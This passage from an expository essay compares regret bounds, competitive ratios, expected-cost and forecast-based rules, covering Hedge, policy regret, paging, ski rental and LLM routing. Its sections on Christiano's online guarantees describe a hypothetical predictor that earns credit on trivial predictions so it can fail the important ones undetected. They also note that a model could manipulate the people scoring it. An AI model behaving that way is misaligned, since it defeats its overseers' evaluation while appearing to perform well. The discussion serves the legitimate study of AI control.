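Breaking ties differently would not help, and neither would any other deterministic rule. As Blum and Mansour point out, an adversary can give a loss of 1 to whichever option the rule is about to choose and 0 to the rest. The rule's total loss over T rounds is then T. At least one of the N options was chosen in at most T/N rounds, and it incurred a loss only in those rounds, so its total loss is at most T/N. To have low regret on every sequence, an agent has to choose at random, and its probabilities must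 not swing from one option to another whenever the lead changes.

### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, analyze, has these properties. It belongs to a family known as multiplicative weights algorithms, and works as follows:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an option at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
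3. When the losses are known, multiply each option's weight by e^(−η × its loss), and go on to the next round.

The learning rate η controls how quickly the agent abandons options that do badly. If η is very large, Hedge behaves much like following the leader, and if η is zero, its weights never change.

The proof that Hedge has low regret tracks the total weight, much as Sleator and Tarjan's proof for lists tracked the number of inversions. The total starts at N. In each round it shrinks by a factor that depends on the agent's own expected loss, because the agent's probabilities are the weights' shares of the total. A standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma makes this precise for losses between 0 and 1:

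ln(new total / old total) ≤ −η × (agent's expected loss) + η²/8

Let L be the agent's expected loss over all T rounds and L* the loss of the best fixed option. Adding up the inequality over the rounds gives

ln(final total) ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8

The final total is also at least as large as the weight of the best option alone, which is e^(−ηL*). Its logarithm is therefore at least −ηL*. Putting the two together and dividing by η yields

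L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the price of learning too slowly, and the second is the price of reacting too strongly. They are equal when η = √((8/T) ln N), and the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this form of the bound to Freund and Schapire. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a cruder estimate to prove a bound twice as large, and leave the sharper bound as an exercise.

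With ten options and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. With a thousand options, it is at most about 186. The number of options matters so little because Hedge learns about all of them in every round, including those it did not choose. On the alternating sequence, Hedge with the recommended η loses about 5.6 in ten rounds, against 9.5 for following the leader and 4.5 for the best fixed option. Over a thousand rounds, Hedge loses about 509, against 999.5 for following the leader and 499.5 for the best fixed option.

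No algorithm can improve on this bound by much. Suppose each option loses 0 or 1 in each round, decided by a separate fair coin flip. Every agent's expected total loss over T rounds is then T/2. The total loss of the best of the N options is lower on average, by about √((T/2) ln N) when T and N are large. By Yao's principle, every algorithm therefore has at least this much regret on some sequence of losses.

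The recommended η depends on T, which an agent may not know. Blum and Mansour have the agent guess T and start again with double the guess whenever it runs past that horizon. This multiplies the bound by a constant, about 3.4.

Limited memory is a more serious restriction. Language models can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, their context window. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that predictors that see only the last L rounds can't in general reduce their average regret below the order of 1/√L. Restarting Hedge every L rounds achieves this rate. With ten options and a memory of a thousand rounds, the average regret is then at most 0.034 per round, but it need not fall further as the agent keeps running. The bound on total regret therefore grows in proportion to T and is no longer sublinear.

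### How weak a fixed comparator can be

The alternating sequence also shows that an agent can have negligible regret and still perform poorly, because the best fixed option performs poorly too. That option loses in about half of the rounds, and Hedge does almost as well. A person watching would notice the pattern by the fifth round and lose nothing from then on.

A partial remedy is to let the options be rules instead of single actions. In the alternating example, we can add a third option that chooses whichever of A and B did worse in the last round. This rule loses at most 0.5 in total. With three options and a thousand rounds, Hedge has a regret of at most 23.4, so it loses less than 24 instead of about 509. The comparator is still fixed because it follows one rule throughout, but that rule can choose different actions in different rounds.

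Since the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, a designer can add a great many rules without raising it much. But running Hedge directly requires keeping a weight for each rule, so computation limits the number of rules long before regret does. Someone also has to think of a good rule, or at least of a class that contains one, because an agent that matches the best rule in the class will still do badly if every rule in it does.

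### Christiano's online guarantees

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, brought this approach into the study of controlling advanced AI. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, he asks what one could safely build from an AI system that predicts well. He compares two definitions of "predicts well", both relative to a class of rival predictors. A batch guarantee requires the system's expected performance on new data from the training distribution to be close to that of the best fixed predictor in the class. An online guarantee requires its total performance on any sequence of data to be close to that of the best fixed predictor for that sequence.

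Christiano prefers the online guarantee. He considers the batch guarantee almost impossible to use rigorously in realistic cases, since the data a system receives after training will usually come from a different distribution than the training data. In his view, the online guarantee is nearly as easy to achieve and requires no assumption about the data. The class of rivals can also be demanding, and might contain every strategy a living human could carry out, including those that learn from experience.

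He also distinguishes two ways regret can grow with the number of rivals. If the system can work out how every rival would have done, as it can in prediction once the true answer is known, regret grows with the logarithm of that number. If the system has to try a strategy to find out how good that strategy is, regret typically grows in proportion to the number. The second case is common for agents that act, because an agent that sends one email never learns how the recipient would have responded to a different one.

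The essay's most important point is that a predictor can match humans in total while failing on the predictions that matter. It might be far better than any human at predicting some trivial detail. Each correct prediction of that detail puts it further ahead of the human comparator, so it can be completely wrong about something else and still perform at human level overall. If, out of 10,000 predictions, it gets 1,000 trivial ones right that the best human strategy would get wrong, it can get 1,000 others wrong and still have zero regret. If fewer than 1,000 of the predictions matter, it can get all of those wrong.

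Christiano calls this behavior very unnatural, but the guarantee does not exclude it. He proposes enlarging the comparison class to include simple modifications of the predictor, such as every strategy a human could carry out while consulting it. A human who relied on the predictor for trivial details and on ordinary judgment for important decisions would clearly do better than the predictor alone, so the treacherous predictor would have high regret. This works for the example, but it makes the standard depend on the system being evaluated, and Christiano finds the approach unsatisfying.

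### Low-stakes decisions

Another way to deal with decisions that matter too much is to assume that there are none. Christiano later defined a setting of this kind, which he calls low-stakes. In it, people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and only its average behavior over a long period matters. The goal is for the total utility to fall short of what an aligned model (one that does what its operators want) would have achieved by at most

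O(ρk√T)

where

- T is the number of decisions;
- ρ is the largest difference in expected utility that one decision can make, supposing the system is aligned from then on;
- k is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, so that the model making decision t + k has trained on all the data up to decision t;
- O( ) means "up to a constant factor", taken as 1 in the examples here.

Suppose each decision can affect at most 0.00001 of the value at stake, the delay is 100 decisions, and the system makes 10,000 decisions. The bound is 0.00001 × 100 × √10,000 = 0.1, so the system loses at most about a tenth of the value.

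That sounds reassuring mostly because the stakes are small. Learning contributes nothing, since ten thousand decisions that are each as bad as possible would also forfeit 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1. The formula improves on this trivial limit only when T is larger than k². With a delay of 10 decisions, it gives 0.01, a tenth of the trivial limit. A sharper bound comes from having k separate learners take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. This replaces the k in the formula with √k, which also gives 0.01 for the original delay of 100.

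If ρ = 1, a single decision can lose everything. With the same delay and horizon, the formula gives a bound of 10,000 times the value at stake, which is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than all of it. Shortening the delay or horizon doesn't help, because ρk√T is at least 1 whenever ρ is 1.

Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train on. He does not claim that the real world is low-stakes. If a system can keep training on the decisions it faces, it will perform badly for a while when the kind of decisions changes, but it will adapt and lose little in the meantime. He also acknowledges that individually harmless decisions can add up to a disaster if people can't understand what the system is doing. In that case, the problem is the objective, since nobody can compute the true utilities that the bound refers to.

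The argument also has a mathematical gap. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, has a regret bound proportional to √T when the losses are convex, meaning roughly that they form a single bowl with no separate valleys. The losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects them to behave similarly anyway, and considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with that. He may be right, but this replaces a theorem about every sequence with an empirical generalization from the sequences people have tried.

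### Objections to relying on averages

In a forum exchange about Christiano's research agenda, several participants questioned how much an online guarantee can contribute to safety. One suggested that, since a regret bound limits total regret, a system that makes all its permitted mistakes during training should have hardly any left to make after deployment. Christiano replied that this was extremely infeasible because the developers would need to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake in advance.

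The participant then pointed out that a system whose regret so far is 1,000 below its bound could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the guarantee. Christiano agreed, and said that one would have to ask 1,001 times, which would probably still be a small part of the training. Similarly, a bound of 107 on Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds allows 107 consecutive disasters, at whatever point the adversary chooses.

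In response to the broader worry, Christiano plans to apply the bound to a system that tests another model by searching for inputs on which that model would behave badly, rather than to decisions where one failure is fatal. If the tester fails 10% of the time, running more tests can make up for it. He hopes this will turn a guarantee about averages into one about the worst case.

Another exchange concerned whether a good average covers the test that matters. A tester might do well on nearly all models but fail on the one its developers are about to use. Christiano answered that the tester would face the question about the current model repeatedly, as roughly half of its tasks, so it could not fail there and still have a good average. This seems a fair reply as long as the tester is learning from its mistakes on that question. It also depends on a condition he accepts, that some learnable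 model can do the testing well. Without one, low regret would only mean that the tester does about as well as the best of a set of models that all test badly.

The most troubling objection was that a system may incur regret after deployment that it did not incur in training, and human feedback could then be very slow compared with the speed at which the system acts. Christiano conceded this too, adding that it is true of any machine-learning system. He was relatively optimistic that the components trained on human judgments could learn enough to cope with arbitrary new situations, and he thought it more likely than not that the human part could be reduced to very simple questions or eliminated. These are forecasts about engineering that do not follow from any regret bound.

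Other participants doubted that decisions can be scored one by one. A single wrong character can crash a program, so a program's value is not the average quality of its characters. Splitting a large task into small decisions and taking votes protects against independent errors, but not against errors that share a cause. Christiano proposed scoring each decision by its marginal effect and training separately against catastrophic failures, meaning failures that nobody can recover from even if they happen in the laboratory. He hoped that a model could avoid these failures by a very wide margin. On both sides, then, the online guarantee covers recoverable mistakes, and something else has to deal with traps, the states from which good performance can never be recovered.

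### When the agent's actions change the sequence

Regret has a deeper problem when the world reacts to the agent. Suppose an agent maintains software and chooses whether to test each change. Testing adds 0.1 to the agent's loss, and skipping the test adds nothing. But if the agent skipped the test last time, the current change adds an extra 0.9, because the agent has to repair what it broke. Over 100 changes, an agent that always skips has a total loss of 0.9 × 99 = 89.1, and an agent that always tests has a total loss of 10.

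Yet the agent that always skips has no regret. Ordinary regret compares an agent's total cost with what another choice would have cost on the same sequence of costs. The skipping agent's sequence already includes the repairs, so testing would have meant paying for every repair and every test, 99.1 in total. The agent that always tests has a regret of 10, because its own sequence was trouble-free and each test wasted 0.1. A low-regret algorithm such as Hedge would therefore learn to skip the tests.

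The Hedge bound still holds here, since its proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, but its usual interpretation fails. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes the comparator in such cases as someone who secretly plays a different action while the adversary keeps reacting to the agent's original actions. An agent can then lower its regret either by doing better or by making the alternatives look worse. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

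Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t when the agent's actions up to then were x₁ to xₜ. Policy regret is

E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

where the X's are the agent's actual, possibly random, actions and E stands for the expected value. The comparator now plays y from the beginning and faces the losses that this would have produced. Always skipping the tests has a policy regret of 89.1 − 10 = 79.1, and always testing has none.

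Christiano drew a similar distinction for AI systems whose users score their actions. One guarantee holds the scoring rules fixed, and the other lets them depend on what the system does. He thought the first was usually easier to achieve and more useful for AI control. A plausible reason is that a system that treats the scores as fixed gains nothing by manipulating the person who gives them. If so, ordinary regret may sometimes be a safer training target because it ignores how the system's actions affect later scoring, even though this also makes it a poor measure of performance.

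Policy regret is the more meaningful measure of performance, but in general no agent can keep it low. Arora and colleagues prove this with a simple adversary. The adversary picks an action y that the agent has some positive probability p of choosing first. Every action has zero loss in the first round. If the agent chose y in that round, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds, and otherwise every action has zero loss. The agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing a different action from y would give zero loss. Policy regret therefore grows linearly with T, although ordinary regret is exactly zero because all actions have the same loss in each round. Learning can't help the agent, because only its first action affects the losses and it chooses that action before receiving any feedback.

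This adversary never forgets. Arora and colleagues show that low policy regret becomes possible again if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. In the software example m is 1, and the same is true when the agent pays a switching cost. Their method takes any algorithm with low ordinary regret and slows it down:

1. Divide the T rounds into batches of s rounds each, with s larger than m.
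2. At the start of each batch, ask the original algorithm for an action, and repeat it throughout the batch.
3. At the end, report the average loss of the batch to the algorithm as if it were the loss of a single round.

Only the first m rounds of a batch can still depend on actions from the batch before. From then on, the losses are exactly those that the agent would have faced if it had always played this action. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

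s × R(T/s) + Tm/s + s

Longer batches reduce the second term, the effect of earlier actions, but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When R grows like the square root of J, the best batch length is proportional to T^(1/3), and policy regret grows like T^(2/3).

Arora and colleagues work this out for bandit feedback, where the agent sees only the loss of the action it took. For two actions and m = 1, the main term of their bound is about 0.2 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.04 after a million. Both values are small enough to tell testing from skipping, which differ by about 0.8 per change. But halving the bound on average regret takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times for ordinary regret. The guarantee also relies on the consequences of any action disappearing after m rounds, which may happen with a software bug but does not happen with a deleted archive.

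### Routing queries among language models

Companies that offer several language models must repeatedly choose which one should answer the next query, which is the kind of problem regret was designed for. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a router with the best single model in hindsight, on arbitrary sequences of queries. The router receives no numerical scores, only users' rankings of the answers, which are easier for people to give than calibrated scores.

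If each ranking reflects only the current answers, and is not too random, no router can guarantee sublinear regret. As a simplified example, suppose model A beats model B on two queries out of three, in no predictable order. If A wins by 0.1 and B by 1, B is better overall, but if A wins by 1 and B by 0.1, A is better overall. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a router can't distinguish them, and in at least one it will forever send a substantial share of the queries to the model that is worse overall.

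Liu and colleagues recover sublinear regret if the models' usefulness changes slowly enough over time. They also recover it without that condition if users rank all the models in every round by their average quality so far, with some randomness in the rankings. The randomness helps because how often one model ranks above another then indicates how much better it is.

In a simulation with four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, the router's average regret fell over time. The test was easier than the setting the theory covers, with prompts drawn at random from a fixed dataset and another model's scores used in place of human preferences. The best single model is also a weak standard when one model is better at creative writing and another at programming, and such differences are the reason to use a router.

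Routers that take the content of each query into account can be measured against a stronger comparator. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes each prompt by d numerical features and lets the router observe answer quality only m times, far fewer than T. If each observation covers every model's answer to the prompt, regret is of order dT/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per query is then of order d/√m, so halving it takes four times as much feedback, and handling more queries without more feedback doesn't reduce it.

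There is a limit to how strong the comparator can be on worst-case sequences. *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (2026), which uses "policy regret" in a different sense from Arora and colleagues, notes that competing with the best query-dependent rule is intractable when an adversary controls both the queries and the rewards. To compete with stronger comparators, researchers usually assume something about the data. In *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, Li and Li (2025) study a company that can keep only a few models running at once while new ones keep appearing. They compare their algorithm with an optimum that knows every model's average quality and cost and changes its selection as better models arrive. The algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower order. But the result requires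 each model's quality to vary around a stable average, which need not hold if an adversary chooses the queries.

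## The case for expected performance under a probability model

A designer who assigns probabilities to events can choose the rule with the lowest expected cost, as well as bound regret. This is average-case analysis, and it becomes Bayesian when the probabilities express the designer's own uncertainty and change as evidence comes in. Its main attraction is that it estimates the cost the agent will actually incur. If an agent faces many independent problems from the same source, its average cost per problem will be close to the expected cost.

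Guarding against rare sequences worsens performance on common ones. When skis cost 10 and 90% of seasons were short, the rule with the best competitive ratio cost 0.6 more per season than the rule with the lowest expected cost. Yao's principle suggests that, to choose the best randomized rule, a Bayesian skier would have to believe that the season is equally likely to end on any morning, however long it has already lasted, and few people who have seen several winters would believe that.

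The most damaging complaint is that the ratio can fail to distinguish good algorithms from bad ones, and the main evidence comes from paging.

### Why three different paging rules have the same ratio

A computer has a large slow memory and a small fast one with room for k pages, which are blocks of data of equal size. A program requests pages one at a time. A request costs nothing if the page is already in fast memory. If it is not, the result is a page fault, which costs 1. The computer must then load the page and, if fast memory is full, evict something to make room. Three simple rules for doing so are:

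- least recently used (LRU), which evicts the page whose last request is furthest in the past;
- first in, first out (FIFO), which evicts the page that has been in fast memory longest;
- flush when full (FWF), which empties the whole of fast memory.

László Bélády showed in the 1960s that when future requests are known, the best choice is to evict the page whose next request is furthest away.

No deterministic rule can have a ratio below k. Suppose a program uses only k + 1 pages. Fast memory holds at most k of them, so an adversary who knows the rule can always request a missing page, and the rule faults every time. When the optimum faults, it evicts the page whose next request is furthest away. It does not fault again until the program requests that page, which happens only after the program has requested each of the k − 1 other pages that were in fast memory. The optimum therefore faults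 at most once in every k requests.

For LRU, the worst-case sequence is a loop through k + 1 pages. If fast memory holds 100 pages and the loop has 101, LRU faults on every request, while the optimal algorithm faults on about one in a hundred. This can occur in practice, for example when a program repeatedly scans a table slightly too large for fast memory.

All three rules achieve the ratio k. The proof divides the request sequence into phases, each as long as possible without including more than k different pages. LRU faults at most k times in a phase, because it never evicts a page until the program has requested k others. FIFO and FWF also fault at most k times. The optimal algorithm faults at least about once per phase, because a phase and the first request after it together involve k + 1 different pages.

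This proof uses only the fact that a rule faults at most k times per phase, so it gives the same result for careful and crude rules. FWF discards pages that the program may need a moment later, and its ratio is still k. In *Resource Augmentation*, Roughgarden (2020) also objects that the ratio is absurdly pessimistic in suggesting that a 100% fault rate may be unavoidable, and that the ratio gets worse as fast memory grows, although real computers with more memory do better relative to the optimum.

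### What happens with real programs

Researchers can test paging rules on traces, which record the pages that real programs requested. *On-Line Caching as Cache Size Varies* (Young, 1991) used a trace of 692,057 requests to 642 pages, recorded while a computer compiled a program, copied a disk and ran two window-system processes. LRU incurred less than 2.5 times as many faults as the optimum at every size of fast memory, whereas the theoretical guarantee for a fast memory that holds 300 pages is a ratio of 300.

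In *On paging with locality of reference*, Albers, Favrholdt and Giel (2005) replayed 22 program traces from two types of computer and found that the ratios of LRU and FIFO were typically no higher than 4. The programs are old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But the gap between 4 and the worst-case ratio of several hundred is too wide for the choice of programs to explain.

The evidence that LRU beats FIFO is less consistent. Borodin, Irani and colleagues (1995), in *Competitive paging with locality of reference*, report that practitioners complain that competitive analysis cannot separate the two, although their performance differs markedly in practice. Albers and colleagues, however, found only a small difference on their traces. FWF is a clearer example of the competitive ratio's weakness, since it has the same ratio as LRU but hardly anyone would choose it.

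Averaging alone does not solve the problem. *Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (2018) recounts a theorem about rules that evict a page only when they need the room. For any sequence length and any number of faults, the number of sequences that cause exactly that many faults is the same for every such rule. LRU and FIFO therefore have the same average number of faults if every sequence is equally likely. This is because a request drawn uniformly at random from N pages misses a full fast memory of k pages with probability 1 − k/N, whichever pages the memory holds.

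Real programs, like real list searches, tend to return to recent items, a pattern known as locality of reference. Suppose fast memory holds two pages, and a program alternates between page A and a page drawn at random from B and C. The long-run fault rates are easy to work out:

| Rule | Competitive ratio | Fault rate if every request is random | Fault rate for the alternating program |
|---|---|---|---|
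| LRU | 2 | 33.3% | 25% |
| FIFO | 2 | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| FWF | 2 | 44.4% | 50% |

On the alternating program, LRU never evicts A, because A is always the more recently used of the two cached pages when a fault occurs. LRU faults only when the random page changes, and no rule could do better, even with foresight. FIFO sometimes evicts A just before the program needs it again. The average ranks the two rules sensibly here, but only because the probability model includes locality. Without locality in the model, there would be no reason to prefer LRU to FIFO.

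### Comparing with an optimum that has less memory

Defenders of competitive analysis have replied by changing the comparison. In resource augmentation, the optimum still knows the future but has room for only h pages, where h is at most k. Sleator and Tarjan proved that

LRU's faults with k pages ≤ k/(k − h + 1) × optimum's faults with h pages + a constant

The proof uses the same phases, shifted by one request. Let p be the first page in a phase. After serving p, the optimum has at most h − 1 other pages in fast memory. From then through the first request of the next phase, the program requests k different pages other than p. The optimum therefore faults at least k − (h − 1) times, while LRU faults at most k times per phase.

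With k = 100, the ratio is 100 if the optimum also has 100 pages, about 9.1 if it has 90, and just under 2 if it has 50. Roughgarden acknowledges that comparing algorithms with different amounts of memory looks unfair, and suggests reading the result as advice to a system designer to work out how much memory an optimal rule would need for acceptable performance, then install twice as much and use LRU. This advice is useful, but FIFO and FWF have the same guarantee, so it gives no reason to choose LRU over them.

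Young (2002), in *On-Line File Caching*, used resource augmentation to explain the low ratios in practice. If a rule does badly compared with the optimum at one memory size, the optimum must be doing much better than the rule, and the rule itself will do nearly as well as that once it has somewhat more memory. Its faults therefore drop sharply between one bad size and another well above it. This cannot happen many times before the number of faults becomes negligible. Young proved that for all but a fraction δ of the memory sizes up to any limit, either the rule faults on at most a fraction ε of requests, or its ratio is at most

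(e/δ) × ln(e/ε)

With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 30, so for at least half of all memory sizes, LRU either faults on at most 1% of requests or has a ratio of at most about 30. That is far better than a ratio of several thousand for a large memory, but still well above the measured values.

### Restricting the adversary

Another reply is to limit which sequences the adversary may choose. Albers and colleagues limit how many different pages a program can request in any stretch of a given length, and assume this limit grows more and more slowly as the stretch gets longer. If L is the length of the shortest stretch that can contain k + 1 different pages, LRU's fault rate is at most (k − 1)/(L − 2), and no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower one. With k = 100 and L = 10,002, LRU faults on at most 0.99% of requests. The corresponding figure for FWF is 1.00%, so the model correctly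 ranks LRU ahead of FWF, but by only about 0.01 percentage points.

In *Quantifying Competitiveness in Paging with Locality of Reference*, Albers and Frascaria (2018) separate LRU from FIFO and FWF much more clearly. They define the distance of a repeated request as the number of different pages the program has requested since it last used that page. LRU faults exactly when this distance is k or more, or when the page is new. The adversary must keep to a given number of requests at each distance but can arrange them in any order. For some sets of distances, LRU's competitive ratio stays constant while those of FIFO and FWF approach k.

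They also computed their bounds for 15 traces of Linux and Windows programs. The bounds on LRU's ratio were typically between 1 and 4, and the upper bound was usually at most 2.5 times the ratio they measured. For one program, a hypercube simulator, the bounds reached 40 at a few memory sizes because of a handful of requests at very long distances. Even so, the theory's predictions come close to the measurements, although it is a worst-case theory and assumes nothing about probabilities.

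Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a diffuse adversary, which picks a probability distribution over request sequences instead of a single sequence. In their version for paging, each page has probability at most ε of being requested next, given the requests so far. If ε is 1, this is the ordinary adversary, and if ε is 1/N for N pages, every request is uniformly random. They showed that LRU has the best competitive ratio of any deterministic rule against this adversary, according to *Modeling Online Paging in Multi-Core Systems* (2024).

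A smoothed adversary similarly chooses an input, which random noise then alters slightly. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced this idea to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimization, is fast in practice despite its terrible worst cases. Noise helps when bad inputs are isolated, but it doesn't help a skier who always buys on day b. Every season of b days or more gives the same ratio, so the adversary can choose a season long enough that adding or removing a few random days doesn't change the ratio.

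### The prophet inequality

The omniscient benchmark can also be used when probabilities are known. Suppose a seller receives a series of offers for a house and must accept or reject each one immediately. The offers are independent, and the seller knows the probability distribution of each one in advance. A prophet who could foresee all the offers would take the highest. In the 1970s, Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston published a proof that the seller can always expect at least half as much as the prophet, and they credited the factor of one half to D. J. H. Garling.

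A simple rule achieves this. Let M be the highest offer, and accept the first offer that reaches the threshold τ = E[M]/2. If p is the probability that at least one offer reaches τ, the seller's expected reward has two parts:

1. With probability p the seller makes a sale for at least τ, which contributes pτ.
2. The seller may also receive more than τ. The house is still unsold when offer Xᵢ arrives with probability at least 1 − p, and this is independent of Xᵢ. The expected excess is therefore at least (1 − p) × Σ E[max(Xᵢ − τ, 0)]. The sum is at least E[M] − τ, which equals τ, so this part contributes at least (1 − p)τ.

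Together they come to at least τ, half of what the prophet expects.

No rule can guarantee a larger fraction. Suppose the first offer is certain to be 1, and the second is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise zero. The seller expects 1 whether the rule takes the first offer or waits for the second. The prophet takes the 100 when it is coming and the 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. As the 100 is made larger and its probability proportionally smaller, the ratio of the prophet's average to the seller's approaches 2.

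Knowing the distributions helps a great deal here. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (Christianson, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the best competitive ratios for a seller who knows only the range of possible prices. If prices lie between 1 and 100, a deterministic rule can guarantee only a tenth of the highest price that appears, and a randomized rule about 28% on average.

Independence matters as much as knowing the distributions. Suppose the offers are 1, 2, 4 and so on, and after each one there is a 50% chance that all later offers will be zero. Waiting for the next offer never changes the seller's expected reward, so every rule has an expected reward of at most 1. With up to 19 offers, the prophet's expected reward is 10, even though the seller's model is correct. A Bayesian would say, as Cui and Dinitz did about ski rental, that the fair comparison is with the best policy.

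### Ski rental with a random signal

In October 2026, Cardas and colleagues weakened the skier's adversary. The adversary can still choose any length of season, but a signal now arrives at a uniformly random moment during it. Only the signal's arrival time is informative. A signal is certain to arrive in the first 20 days if the season lasts 20 days, but has only a 2% chance of doing so if the season lasts 1,000.

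The best ratio falls from 2 to about 1.478 for deterministic rules and from about 1.58 to 1.438 for random ones. These figures average over the time of the signal but not over the length of the season, for which the skier needs no distribution at all. A very simple rule comes close. If skis cost as much as 100 days' rent, it is roughly as follows:

- If the signal arrives before day 12, rent for the rest of the season, however long it lasts.
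- If it arrives between day 12 and day 37, buy on day 100.
- If it has not arrived by day 37, buy then.

This rule has a ratio of 1.489. Its instruction never to buy after an early signal is surprising because it leaves the skier's cost unbounded. In a season of 10,000 days, the signal has only about a 0.12% chance of arriving before day 12, but if it does, the skier pays 100 times the optimum. The ratio already includes this possibility, which looks harmless because the chance of an early signal falls as fast as the resulting loss grows.

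### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is designed to expose such losses. At level δ, it is the average cost over the worst 1 − δ fraction of outcomes. At δ = 0 it is the ordinary expected cost, and as δ approaches 1 it approaches the worst possible cost.

In the season of 10,000 days, the rule's average cost over the worst 1% of outcomes is about 13 times the optimum. Cardas and colleagues also describe a rule that always buys by day 100. Its ratio is slightly higher, at 1.55, but its average cost over the worst 1% of outcomes in the same season is only 1.56 times the optimum, and it never costs more than twice the price of the skis. Many people would accept a 4% increase in the guaranteed average for that protection, though someone who considered only expected cost would have no reason to.

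Christianson and colleagues build CVaR into the competitive ratio for ordinary ski rental, without a signal. The adversary chooses the worst season, and CVaR applies only to the skier's random choices. The random rule that is best on average is risky. If skis cost 10 days' rent, a skier following it buys on the first day about 6% of the time. In a one-day season, the skier's average cost over the worst 10% of draws is then about 6.4 times the optimum. Always buying on day 10 would match the optimum in that season.

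When the skier can buy at any moment, the best achievable ratio rises from about 1.58 at δ = 0 towards 2 as δ approaches 1, and randomizing always helps a little. When the skier must rent by the whole day, randomizing stops helping once 1 − δ falls below a level of order 1/log b, and the best rule is then to buy on day b. When δ is at most of order 1/b, the usual random rule remains optimal. With b = 10, for example, it guarantees a ratio of 1.56 at δ = 0.05, compared with 1.54 at δ = 0.

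A designer can also apply CVaR to a probability model of the world, as people do in finance. But the result then depends on the model's worst outcomes, which have the least evidence behind them. For example, the worst 0.1% of a 1,000-season record is a single season.

### When the distribution is wrong or changes

Expected cost is sensitive to errors in the probabilities. Suppose the model's probability for any set of events is off by at most ε, and costs range from 0 to M. The expected cost of any rule is then off by at most εM, so the rule that looks best can have a true expected cost up to 2εM higher than that of the best rule. If ε is 1%, this bound is 0.2 when costs never exceed 10, but 200 when one possible mistake costs 10,000. In the second case, the model is almost no help in choosing a rule.

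Testing does not easily remove this uncertainty. An agent that completes 1,000 independent trials without a disaster could still have a disaster rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If a disaster costs 10,000, the expected cost per trial could be from 0 to 30. Developers' measured success rates for AI agents have the same limitation, even if the agents' later tasks exactly resemble the tests.

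Cardas and colleagues calculate how sensitive their result is to the assumption that the signal is uniformly distributed. If the signal's true probability density differs from the uniform one by at most d at every point, the best deterministic ratio rises by at most about 2.7d, so a deviation of 10% gives a ratio of at most 1.75. Beyond about 19%, the bound is worse than the ratio of 2 that a skier can guarantee by ignoring the signal, and if every signal arrived on the first morning, the skier would never buy.

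A change in the request distribution after deployment can do more damage than an error in the initial model. One natural paging rule counts how often the program has ever requested each page and evicts the page with the lowest count. *Modeling Online Paging in Multi-Core Systems* proves that both this rule and LRU stay within a constant factor of the optimum in expectation when requests follow a fixed power-law distribution, where a few pages account for much of the demand. But suppose fast memory holds 100 pages, and a program spreads a million requests evenly over 100 pages before moving on to loop through another 100. Each old page has a count of 10,000, so the counting rule keeps nearly all of them and faults on about the next million requests. LRU faults only 100 times, because by then it has loaded all the new pages.

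A Bayesian would correctly answer that the problem is a model that does not allow for change. The designer could give less weight to old requests or assign some probability to a sudden move to new pages. But the designer has to choose how quickly the old evidence should fade, and any possibility given zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Learning the new distribution also takes time. This delay is tolerable in paging because each mistake causes one page fault and the rule can do better on the next request.

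## The case for forecasts with a worst-case fallback

A rule tuned to a forecast can perform badly when the forecast is wrong, but ignoring forecasts wastes useful information. Since about 2018, many computer scientists have looked for rules that use a forecast of unknown quality and still keep a worst-case guarantee. The forecast usually comes from a machine-learning model trained on past data, but the guarantee must hold even if an adversary chose the forecast.

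### Consistency and robustness

The consistency of such a rule is its competitive ratio when the forecast is perfect, and its robustness is its competitive ratio when the forecast can be arbitrarily wrong. The two are equal for a rule that ignores the forecast, and in deterministic ski rental they are at least 2 − 1/b. A rule that uses the forecast is designed to have a consistency well below that, in exchange for a somewhat higher robustness.

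Thodoris Lykouris and Sergei Vassilvitskii introduced these terms in work on caching. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 paper, applied them to ski rental. Let y be the forecast length of the season, D the true length, and η = |y − D| the error in days. The obvious rule is to buy on the first morning if y is at least b, and otherwise never to buy. The rule is optimal when the forecast is perfect, so its consistency is 1.

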